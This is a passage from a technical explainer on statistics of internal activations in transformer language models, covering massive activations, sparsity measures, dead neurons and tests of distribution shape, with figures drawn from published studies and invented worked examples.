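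Sun and colleagues trace the effect to attention. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is useful to attend to. In the layers after massive activations appear, most of the weight goes to the tokens that carry them, a pattern called an attention sink. The value vectors of these tokens are nearly the same for every input, so the head adds a nearly constant vector to the stream. When the team trained a small GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head, which can supply such a constant directly, massive activations didn't form and the validation result was the same. Three other ways of adding a bias to attention didn't prevent them.

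### Outlier features

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, described earlier in work on model compression. A massive activation is a single entry in the table of tokens and coordinates, while an outlier feature is a whole column in which large values are common. Sun and colleagues used a 2022 definition by Dettmers and colleagues, which counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 25% of layers and on more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these coordinates had massive activations.

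Percentiles distinguish outlier features from massive activations. At a layer where a coordinate meets the outlier-feature criterion, the 94th percentile of its magnitude is above 6. In the 2,048-token example, the 99.9th percentile is below 2, and only the maximum reveals the massive activation. Removing first tokens would leave an outlier feature's mean and variance almost unchanged. For compression, a number format with a wider range for a few coordinates would handle outlier features but might not cover a massive activation in another coordinate.

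### Other models

The 2024 interventions covered two language models from one family. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated them on many more models, this time including the beginning-of-sequence token. When replacing values with the mean, they averaged first tokens and later tokens separately because the two differ greatly in scale. Some of their WikiText perplexities follow.

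| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their mean is harmless in every row of the table, so their constancy generalises well. How much they matter varies between models, even within a family: Gemma-7B and Gemma-3-12B are near opposite ends of the range. OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues looked for a property that predicts how much they matter and found only a weak pattern. Massive activations tend to matter more where their values rise steeply in the first layers, stay flat, and fall steeply at the end, though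 Gemma-7B is an exception.

When zeroing the values does no harm, the result is also hard to interpret. In models such as OPT, the values build up gradually over many layers, so zeroing them at one early layer may remove only what has accumulated so far, and later layers may rebuild the rest. The OPT row is therefore weaker evidence that the values are useless than the LLaMA row is that they are essential.

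Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, got intermediate results in small models. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia-160M cut its accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones cut it only to 40.6%. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing random ones made no real difference. They also found massive activations outside transformers, in an image classifier (ResNet18) and in a plain feed-forward network with residual connections trained on handwritten digits.

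Some exceptions affect how to collect the statistics. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the input began with the opening marker, so including or omitting it could change a coordinate's variance by orders of magnitude. In Falcon-7B and two Gemma 3 models, they found massive activations on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". A rule that excludes only first tokens and punctuation would miss these. They had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit precision because the values exceeded the range of float16.

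Nearly any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a sequence. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a different group from the 2024 team, tested every vocabulary item in first position in seven LLaMA and Qwen models. At least 98% of the items produced massive activations, including 127,956 of 128,256 in Llama 3 8B, although the same items rarely did so later in a sequence. The first token can attend only to itself, which turns each attention layer into a fixed linear map at that position. This is a strong reason to compute the mean and variance of first tokens separately, since their activations depend much more on the position than on the word.

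### How the values arise

In the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, one or two early blocks, usually feed-forward, add the massive values to the residual stream. The values pass through the middle layers unchanged, and one or more late blocks cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. A mean or variance taken only at the last layer would therefore miss them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found across model families that the massive values originate in a single layer. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the normalisation step amplifies the first token unusually strongly and the feed-forward layer then amplifies it much further.

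Researchers disagree to some extent about what triggers the amplification. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that on the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU passes its input through almost unchanged. The product of the gate and up-projection is then approximately quadratic in the layer's input h, and so is each output coordinate. For the coordinates with massive activations, one direction s dominates and the output is close to λ(s·h)² for a large constant λ, so doubling the input's component along s roughly quadruples the output.

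Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the assumption about SiLU in six models and found it roughly true in only one. They attribute the effect to a single coordinate of the feed-forward layer's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In a random five-token sequence, this coordinate was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 on the others. Every other coordinate of the first token was below 2 in magnitude. The layer's output on the first token contained values of around 400.

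They then fed the layer random vectors from a heavy-tailed distribution. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. The random vectors are unlike the layer's normal inputs, but the contrast between coordinates is sharp. Both their theory and the other account predict that the output grows with the square of the input, but they differ on what starts the amplification. Ranking values in the residual stream by magnitude would find those near 400 but miss the value of 8.8 that controls them.

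### Does a model need them?

The zeroing experiments show that some trained models depend on their massive activations, but not that a model trained differently would need any. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying one setting at a time. The standard recipe gave a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Removing weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) raised the largest activation to 12,275 and made perplexity slightly worse, at 10.4. Compared with the standard recipe, doubling the training data reduced the largest activation to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced it to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8, and also changing how the model normalises queries and keys reduced it to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Attention sinks persisted in both models with the added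 normalisation. The group concludes that massive activations are a by-product of where standard transformers put their normalisation.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations are functional. He trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with two residual streams, one for intermediate work and a protected one used to compute the prediction. If massive activations exist only because a single stream has to do both jobs, they should be absent from the protected stream, but they formed there too. In the larger model, the protected stream's most prominent coordinate was 3.4 times as large on the first token as on average, compared with 1.0 times in a standard model.

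These ratios make the result hard to apply to massive activations in the 2024 sense. A ratio of 1.0 means the standard model's coordinate was no larger on first tokens than elsewhere, which is how an outlier feature behaves. The coordinate in the 2,048-token example would have a ratio of about 1,500. The training experiments at 7 billion parameters seem to be better evidence, and they suggest that a model can do without massive activations if its architecture allows for it. However, Owen and colleagues found that the remedy that worked in GPT-2, an extra key and value, did not reduce the largest activation in a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which was 1,512 with the change and 1,416 without it.

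### Training seeds

Sun and colleagues found the coordinates largely unchanged after a trained model was fine-tuned for chat, but they differ between training runs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. The three leading coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version; 110, 345 and 27 in the second; and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first version, the leading coordinates had settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. Anyone who retrains a model therefore has to find the coordinates to exclude again.

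The same study shows that the ratio of the largest value to the median, one of the two criteria in the usual definition, can mislead. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, this ratio kept rising through training even after the largest value had peaked and begun to decline, because the median fell faster. Owen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rescaled weights during training. The largest activation in their LLaMA model fell from 1,416 to 235, but the median fell from 0.8 to 0.2, so the model still met the definition. A report should therefore include the largest value and the median along with their ratio.

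Several large coordinates can also contribute to the same behavior. When McClendon and colleagues removed one leading coordinate at a time in Pythia-410m at step 16,000, attention to the sink token fell by 0.004 to 0.015. Removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Testing only the largest coordinate would have made it seem almost unimportant.

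## Sparsity: how often a component is active

The firing fraction of a component is the share of tokens on which its activation exceeds a threshold, and sparsity is one minus that share. If activations can take either sign, the threshold can apply to the signed value or to the magnitude, and the two can give very different results. At a threshold of 0.25, the invented "Lisbon" neuron has a firing fraction of 1/6 for the signed value and 5/6 for the magnitude, because four of its negative values are −0.3 or lower.

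Some papers use "sparsity" for the firing fraction itself. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons, which have close counterparts in other training runs, fire less often than other neurons. They call this low activation sparsity, which most readers would take to mean that the neurons fire more often. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (Magyar, 2015), a study of recordings from the human brain, also defines a neuron's sparsity as the fraction of stimuli that trigger a response. A "sparsity of 0.02" can therefore mean that a component is active on 2% of inputs or on 98%, depending on the definition.

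### Exact zeros

With ReLU or squared ReLU, a neuron counts as active when its output is above zero, so there is no threshold to choose. *BitSparse* reports 92.7% zeros for Nemotron-H-8B, averaged over 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens of web text. Each feed-forward layer has 21,504 neurons, so about 1,560 are active on a typical token. Among the layers listed, sparsity ranges from 86.5% in layer 27 to 97.2% in layer 1. It varies little between sequences; the least sparse sequence averaged 91.8% across layers.

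The same paper tracks a 162-million-parameter language model through training. About half of its feed-forward values were zero at the start, as expected if untrained weights produce positive and negative inputs equally often. The share then rose quickly to about 82%, although the training objective did not reward zeros.

Rounding can produce extra zeros. *BitSparse* counts zeros after squaring and notes that the squares of very small positive values may round to zero. The model ran in bfloat16, where this happens only to values below about 10⁻¹⁹, so the effect is probably negligible. In float16, any value below about 0.00017 would become zero when squared, which could matter for a layer with many small activations.

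GELU and SiLU rarely produce exact zeros. An input of −3 becomes −0.004 after GELU and −0.14 after SiLU. If a component counts as active when its magnitude exceeds 0.1, this input leaves it inactive with GELU but active with SiLU. With a threshold of zero, models using either function have a sparsity of about 0%.

Counting only values above zero as active avoids part of this problem. GELU and SiLU preserve the sign of their input, so the fraction of active values is the same before and after the nonlinearity. But this threshold counts both −0.14 and −0.004 as inactive, even though −0.14 may have a noticeable effect on the residual stream.

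### Choosing a threshold

A threshold can make a component look sparse even if it has no off state. Suppose a component's activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If activations with magnitudes below the threshold count as inactive, thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 give sparsities of 8%, 38% and 68%, though none of these thresholds marks a boundary between two kinds of behavior.

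The table compares this component with two others that also have a root-mean-square value of 1. One follows a Laplacian distribution, and the other is zero on 90% of tokens and 3.16 on the rest.

| Threshold on magnitude | Gaussian | Laplacian | On-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 51% | 90% |
| 1 | 68% | 76% | 90% |
| 2 | 95% | 94% | 90% |

At a threshold of 2, the Gaussian component has the highest sparsity of the three and the on-off component has the lowest. Sparsity at a single threshold doesn't show how the components compare at other thresholds, so it is better to report several or plot the whole curve. A long flat stretch, like the one in the last column, indicates a gap between small and large values, and any threshold inside the gap gives the same sparsity. If the curve rises steadily, as it does for the other two components, no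 threshold naturally separates "off" from "on".

The fraction of activations above a positive threshold also depends on their scale, which can be arbitrary. If we double a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halve its output vector, the neuron still adds the same vectors to the residual stream. But its activations are twice as large, so more of them exceed a threshold of 0.5, while the fraction above zero stays the same.

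One remedy is to set the threshold as a multiple of the component's own root-mean-square value. Another, useful for comparing neurons, is to multiply each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector, which gives the size of what the neuron adds to the stream, and apply the threshold to that. The first remedy fails if massive activations are present. The invented coordinate with a value of 2,500 on one token in 2,048 has a root-mean-square value of about 55. With a threshold at a tenth of that, only the first token counts as active, so the coordinate's sparsity is 99.95%. The root-mean-square value should therefore come from a sample without first tokens or other extreme values.

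### Sign combinations in gated neurons

A gated neuron applies SiLU to its gate and multiplies the result by its up-projection. SiLU maps negative inputs to small negative values, not to zero, so the neuron can still be active when its gate is negative.

| Gate before SiLU | Up-projection | Gate after SiLU | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
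| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |
| −8 | −2 | −0.003 | 0.005 |

Only the last row resembles a closed gate. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out that a weakly negative gate still lets a signal through but reverses its sign. They describe an idealised neuron whose gate detects that a verb is likely to come next, and whose up-projection and output vector both point towards the word "review". If a verb is likely and the stream points towards "review", the neuron pushes the stream further that way. If a verb is slightly unlikely, the gate is weakly negative and the neuron pushes the stream away from "review". A count that treated negative gates as "off" would miss this second effect.

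The sign of a gated neuron's activations is also a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze note that negating both the up-projection vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. But this flips the sign of every activation, so a neuron with positive activations on 30% of tokens becomes one with positive activations on 70%. The firing fraction above zero is therefore of little use for the product in a gated neuron. It is more informative for the gate, whose sign isn't arbitrary because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

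A fuller description includes how often each of the four sign combinations occurs. The GLUScope tool counts this for every neuron in OLMo-7B, using 45,734 texts with more than 20 million tokens in total. For each combination, it also records averages and the 16 most extreme examples. The counts showed that the "again" neuron described earlier often had a positive gate and a negative up-projection, typically before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later". Gerstner and Schütze had wrongly predicted from the neuron's two similar input weight vectors that the gate and up-projection would share a sign on most tokens, making the activation positive.

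For a gated neuron, a report could give the frequency of each sign combination of the gate and up-projection, and a sparsity curve for the magnitude of their product. Doubling the up-projection and halving the output vector changes this curve but nothing downstream, so the thresholds should account for the length of the output vector.

### Over tokens and across components

The 92.7% figure for Nemotron-H is an average over all tokens and all neurons in the measured layers, so very different firing patterns could produce it. For example, a layer of 100 neurons would be 93% sparse if each neuron fired on 7% of tokens, or if seven neurons fired on every token and the other 93 never fired. Compressing the zeros would save about the same amount of memory in both cases. But the difference matters for interpretability, because the neurons are selective only in the first case.

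The average can't distinguish these cases because the mean firing fraction across neurons always equals the mean share of neurons active per token. Both are the fraction of active entries in the same table of tokens and neurons. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how much firing fractions vary between neurons and how much the number of active neurons varies between tokens. The firing fractions are all 7% in the first layer, but either 0% or 100% in the second.

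Neuroscientists often use a measure of sparseness that needs no threshold, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. For non-negative values r₁, …, rₙ, it is

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n),

the squared mean divided by the mean square. It lies between 1/n, when a single value is non-zero, and 1, when all values are equal and positive. If a component has the same positive value on a fraction f of tokens and is zero on the rest, a equals f. The measure thus extends the firing fraction to components whose activity is graded, and like the firing fraction it is low when activity is sparse. Some papers report 1 − a, or a rescaled version of it, so that higher numbers mean sparser activity.

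The sparsity measure a is the squared mean divided by the mean square. With four tokens, the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a mean square of 4, so a is 0.25. The values 3, 1, 0 and 0 have the same mean but a mean square of 2.5, so a is 0.4. The firing fraction at zero is 0.5 for the second set, but a is lower because one of the two active tokens accounts for three quarters of the total activation. Multiplying every value by a constant doesn't change a, so it avoids the problem of arbitrary scale.

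The same formula works down a column of the activation table or along a row, but the results can be very different. In the small table of four invented neurons, after applying ReLU, neuron 3 has a = 0.9998 over the six tokens because its values all stay near 9. It's about as far from sparse as possible, yet its constant high activation makes the layer look sparse on every token. On "Rain", for example, the four neurons have the values 0, 0.3, 9.1 and 0, which give a = 0.27, close to the minimum of 0.25 for four neurons.

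The measure isn't suitable for signed activations without adjustment. A Gaussian component with mean 0 has a = 0, which makes it seem perfectly sparse. Taking absolute values first gives more sensible values of a for the three components in the threshold table: 0.64 (Gaussian), 0.50 (Laplacian) and 0.10 (on-off), which matches the intuitive order. But this treats strong negative activations as equivalent to strong positive ones, which may not be what the researcher wants.

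Because the denominator contains squares, a is also sensitive to extreme values. For the invented coordinate with one massive activation in 2,048 tokens, a is 0.0009 with the first token included and 0.64 without it. A low value can come from many exact zeros or from a long tail, and a alone doesn't distinguish them, so the sparsity curve is still worth reporting too.

### How many values a model can do without

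Another approach is to set small activations to zero and measure how many the model can lose before its performance suffers. Szatkowski and colleagues do this with a top-p rule. For each token, the rule keeps the largest entries of an activation vector by magnitude until their absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, the absolute values in the vector (8, −5, 3, 2, 1, 1) add up to 20. With p = 0.8, the kept values must add up to at least 16 in magnitude, so the rule keeps 8, −5 and 3 and zeroes the other three, giving a sparsity of 50%. With p = 0.9, it also keeps the 2, and the sparsity falls to 33%.

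They apply the rule with the same p in every layer, vary p, and measure accuracy on nine tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning. Critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. They test Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Some results for models without instruction tuning follow, in percent.

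| Model | Product of gate and up-projection | Gate | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama3.2-1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 47.9 |
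| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 54.1 |

In every model, the product tolerates the most zeros. In most of these models, the gate tolerates fewer zeros than the layer's input does, or about the same number, even though the gate has passed through a function that shrinks negative values. This is further evidence against thinking of the gate as a switch.

Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. The trend is steady in Gemma 3 and Llama but uneven in Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model tolerates more zeros in the product than the 32-billion-parameter one. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because depth and width don't grow in proportion across the Qwen models, which seems plausible, but they don't test it. Model size alone is a poor predictor of an untested model's critical sparsity.

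Instruction tuning raised the product's critical sparsity from 74.1% to 84.1% in Gemma3-27B but lowered it from 71.2% to 59.8% in Qwen2.5-3B. The paper describes the differences between pretrained and instruction-tuned models as consistent across architectures, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in Qwen2.5-3B.

Critical sparsity also varies considerably between tasks. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks where their accuracy is high, but the pattern is loose. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, critical sparsity ranged from about 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A threshold tuned on one dataset may therefore remove too much on another. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, sparsity averaged over experts was very similar across tasks.

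These percentages come from an intervention, so they are not comparable with firing fractions or counts of exact zeros. Skipping the zeros in Nemotron-H leaves its output unchanged, while the 74.1% for Gemma3-27B includes many non-zero values whose removal may lower accuracy by up to 1%. A critical sparsity of 50% means that removing the smaller half of the entries together causes little loss of accuracy on these tasks, not that half the components are off on a typical token.

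Even a vector with no off state can lose many of its entries this way. If the entries of a long vector follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, the top-p rule at p = 0.9 zeroes about 35% of them. Those entries account for only 2.4% of the vector's squared length, so zeroing them would plausibly have little effect on later layers. The layer input in Llama3.1-8B has a critical sparsity of 37.3%, and the corresponding vectors in the closely related Llama-3-8B look roughly Gaussian. The 37.3% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a sparse code. The figures above 70% for the product are harder to explain this way.

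The choice of rule seems to have a limited effect. Keeping a fixed number of entries gave almost the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as the top-p rule, while keeping all entries above a fixed fraction of the largest one did worse in some settings. Massive activations are a problem for the top-p rule. If one entry accounts for 95% of the total, the rule at p = 0.9 keeps that entry and zeroes the rest. Szatkowski and colleagues saw unusually high sparsity in some of Gemma3-27B's gates and attribute it to such values. They also note that zeros can appear even at p = 1, where the rule should keep everything, because the smallest entries are lost to rounding when added to a huge total.

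### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons have a firing fraction of zero on the whole corpus. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron dead if it never activated across a corpus of more than 20 million tokens, drawn from sources including Wikipedia, code, legal texts and Reddit. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of each network, where the remaining neurons also fired less often than neurons elsewhere.

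These results are about an architecture that most newer language models have abandoned. With GELU or SiLU, calling a neuron "dead" requires a threshold, just as measuring sparsity does. The results are still relevant to newer models with squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H, for example, the 92.7% of activations that are zero could come partly from neurons that never fire, though we can't work out how many such neurons there are from the average alone.

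As Voita and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that never fired may be unable to fire, or it may respond to something too rare to appear in the corpus. The data can put an upper limit on how often it fires. If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability r, it stays silent on all N tokens with probability (1 − r)ᴺ, or about e^(−rN) when r is small. This probability is below 5% when rN is greater than ln 20, about 3, so the firing rate is at most about 3/N with 95% confidence.

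For 20 million tokens, the limit on the firing rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or one token in about 6.7 million. OPT was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a neuron firing at that rate would have fired about 27,000 times during training, if the rate and the mix of text had stayed the same. A neuron that never fires on the test corpus may therefore still have been useful during training.

The limit applies to one neuron chosen in advance. A simple correction extends it to all 36,864 neurons in a feed-forward layer of the largest OPT model at once, with 95% confidence, by replacing 3/N with about 13.5/N. Tokens from the same document are also correlated, which weakens the limit further. However large the sample, the limit holds only for the kind of text sampled.

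The same uncertainty arises in neuroscience, where samples are much smaller. Magyar analysed recordings from patients who saw about 97 images each. Of 1,194 recorded units in the hippocampus (some of which combined signals from more than one neuron), 1,019 responded to none of the images. For each of these, the limit on the response probability is about 3%. Magyar assumed that response probabilities across all the neurons follow a beta distribution, and estimated a much lower average of 0.16%. Pooling neurons gives a more precise estimate, but a beta distribution gives no probability to a rate of exactly zero, so using one means assuming that none of the silent neurons is dead.

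At least some of the silent neurons in OPT's early layers may fire rarely rather than never. In the 66-billion-parameter model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that detect specific tokens, usually variants of one word. For example, a neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter. Such a neuron fires about as often as its word appears in the corpus, so one that detected a sufficiently rare word would have looked dead.

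Other neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content. Like GPT-2's neurons for the opening marker, they would look inactive in a sample without those positions. The opening marker accounted for most of the activations of many OPT neurons, so Voita and colleagues excluded it when identifying token detectors.

The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. It applies normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block, while the other OPT models apply it before. Voita and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference, but only one model normalises this way, so the comparison can't rule out other causes.

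Recording values before ReLU helps to show how likely a silent neuron is to activate on other text. If its highest input over 20 million tokens is −0.02, slightly different text might well activate it. If the highest input is −6 and the values vary little, activation is much less likely, though still possible on text unlike anything in the corpus.

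## Shape: skew, heavy tails and one peak or two

Two neurons can have the same mean, variance and firing fraction but very different distributions of values. One may spread its values evenly around the mean, while the other stays near one value on most tokens and jumps to a much higher one on the rest. Researchers describe such differences with skewness, kurtosis and tests for the number of peaks. Each reduces a histogram to one number, so very different histograms can give the same result.

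### Skewness and kurtosis

Skewness and kurtosis both use standardised activations, z = (x − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations each value lies from the mean. Skewness is the average of z³ over tokens. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and usually positive if the longer tail is on the high side. Kurtosis is the average of z⁴. It is 1.8 for a uniform distribution, 3 for a Gaussian and 6 for a Laplacian. Some papers, including *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, so a value of 4 is ambiguous unless the formula is given.

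Adding a constant to every activation, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes neither statistic, so both avoid the scale problem that affects thresholds. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the sign of the skewness. The sign of the product in a gated neuron is a matter of convention, so only the size of its skewness is informative.

An invented neuron, recorded before the nonlinearity, has two states. It is off for 98% of tokens, with values that follow a Gaussian with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. It is on for the other 2%, with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Its overall mean is 0.98 × (−2) + 0.02 × 3 = −1.90. The spread within the two states contributes 0.98 × 0.25 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.265 to the variance, and the distance between their means contributes 0.98 × 0.02 × 5² = 0.49, for a total of 0.755. The firing fraction at a threshold of zero is 2.0%.

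For a Gaussian state with standard deviation s, centred at a distance d from the overall mean, the average cubed deviation is d³ + 3ds² and the average fourth-power deviation is d⁴ + 6d²s² + 3s⁴.

| State | Share of tokens | d | Average cubed deviation | Average fourth-power deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 98% | −0.1 | −0.076 | 0.203 |
| On | 2% | 4.9 | 132.3 | 723.5 |

Weighted by each row's share, the cubes average 2.57 and the fourth powers average 14.67. Dividing these by σ³ = 0.656 and σ⁴ = 0.570 gives a skewness of about 3.9 and a kurtosis of about 25.7. The 2% of tokens in the on state account for 99% of the kurtosis, so estimates of kurtosis are unstable in small samples. If the activations are recorded after a ReLU instead, the same neuron has a skewness of 7.9 and a kurtosis of 67.

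Kurtosis is much more sensitive to values far from the mean than to the shape of the peak, because it averages the fourth power of each value's z-score. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* calls the common description of kurtosis as a measure of peakedness "not strictly true". A value half a standard deviation from the mean has a z⁴ of 0.06, while one five standard deviations away has a z⁴ of 625. All the values within one standard deviation together contribute at most 1 to the average, whatever the shape of the peak they form. For example, if 99.9% of values are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the rest are half at −20 and half at 20, the distribution has a flat top and a kurtosis of 298. A triangular distribution, which comes to a sharp point, has a kurtosis of only 2.4.

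The lowest possible kurtosis is 1, which requires two equally likely values and no others. Skewed distributions can have lighter tails than a Gaussian, although the same article says their tails are always heavier. For example, a variable that is 1 on 30% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a skewness of 0.87 and a kurtosis of 1.76, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

At the other extreme, the invented coordinate with one massive activation in 2,048 tokens has a skewness of 45 and a kurtosis of about 2,046, the maximum for a sample of that size. A kurtosis close to the context length or the number of tokens is therefore a reason to check the first tokens before looking for other explanations.

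### Histograms and mixture fits

It is best to look at a histogram with a logarithmic count scale before testing anything. In an ordinary histogram of the two-state neuron, the on peak is 1/98 as tall as the off peak, so on a plot 10 centimetres tall it is about a millimetre high and easy to miss. On a log scale it stands out, because the density between the peaks falls to about a fortieth of the on peak's height. A log scale also makes tails easier to identify, since a Gaussian becomes a downward-curving parabola and the tails of a Laplacian become straight lines.

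A mixture fit models the values as coming from two Gaussians, one for each state, and estimates the mean, standard deviation and share of each. The usual algorithm starts from a guess and computes the probability that each activation came from each Gaussian. It then recalculates the means, standard deviations and shares using those probabilities as weights, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. With the true parameters of the two-state neuron, an activation of 0 has a 25% probability of belonging to the on state, and an activation of 0.5 has a 99% probability. The two states are equally likely near 0.1, so that value can serve as a firing threshold based on the neuron's own activations.

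Two Gaussians can fit the values better than one even when the distribution has only one peak. For example, if 90% of values come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and 10% come from a Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3, the combined distribution has a single peak, heavy tails and a kurtosis of 8.3. A heavy-tailed distribution with no distinct states may also be fit better by two Gaussians, so the estimated means and their separation matter more than the improvement in fit when checking for two peaks.

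### Testing for two peaks

The bimodality coefficient is the squared skewness plus 1, divided by the kurtosis. Kurtosis is always at least the squared skewness plus 1, so the coefficient can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the data take exactly two values. *Lottery Spending* uses the same inequality to explain why heavily skewed survey data have such high kurtosis. The coefficient is 1/3 for a Gaussian and 5/9, or about 0.56, for a uniform distribution. By convention, a coefficient above 5/9 suggests two peaks.

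The two-state neuron scores 0.64, so the convention correctly classifies it as having two peaks. But it also classifies some single-peaked distributions this way. The square of a standard Gaussian variable follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose density is highest at zero and falls steadily from there. Its skewness is √8 and its kurtosis is 15, so it scores (8 + 1)/15 = 0.6. Squared ReLU produces a similar case. If a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean zero, its output is zero on half of the tokens, and larger positive outputs are steadily rarer. This output has a skewness of 3.9, a kurtosis of 25.3 and a coefficient of 0.65. These are all close to the values for the two-state neuron, so they can't be used to tell which of the two neurons has a distinct on state.

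The coefficient can also miss real peaks. An equal mixture of two Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1 and with means 3 apart, has a coefficient of only 0.49, even though the density between the peaks dips to about 64% of their height. Rare states are even harder to detect. The table keeps the invented neuron's two states fixed and changes only how often it is on.

| Share of tokens in the on state | Skewness | Kurtosis | Bimodality coefficient |
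|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 0.86 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 25.7 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 30.2 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 12.7 | 0.15 |

All five distributions have two well-separated peaks, but the coefficient drops below the cutoff once the on state is as rare as 1%. The kurtosis ranges from less than half the Gaussian value to ten times it. Searching for high kurtosis is therefore a poor way to find neurons that behave like switches, because it would miss every switch that is on about half the time.

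Hartigan's dip test checks for more than one peak without using skewness or kurtosis. It compares the data's cumulative distribution (the fraction of values at or below each point) with that of the closest single-peaked distribution. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two. The p-value is usually the fraction of uniform samples of the same size whose dip is at least as large.

The dip test can also miss rare peaks, because the dip depends on how many tokens the smaller peak contains. For the two-state neuron, the dip is only about 0.003. Uniform samples of 10,000 tokens exceed a threshold of roughly 0.005 one time in 20, so at that sample size the test would probably miss the second peak, even though the neuron fires about 200 times. With a million tokens, the threshold falls to about 0.0005, and the test should detect the peak easily.

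But at that size, rounding causes false positives. In bfloat16, the representable values near −2 are so far apart that the off state alone can fail the test. Moving each value to a random point within its rounding interval before running the test should fix this.

### Exact tests and large samples

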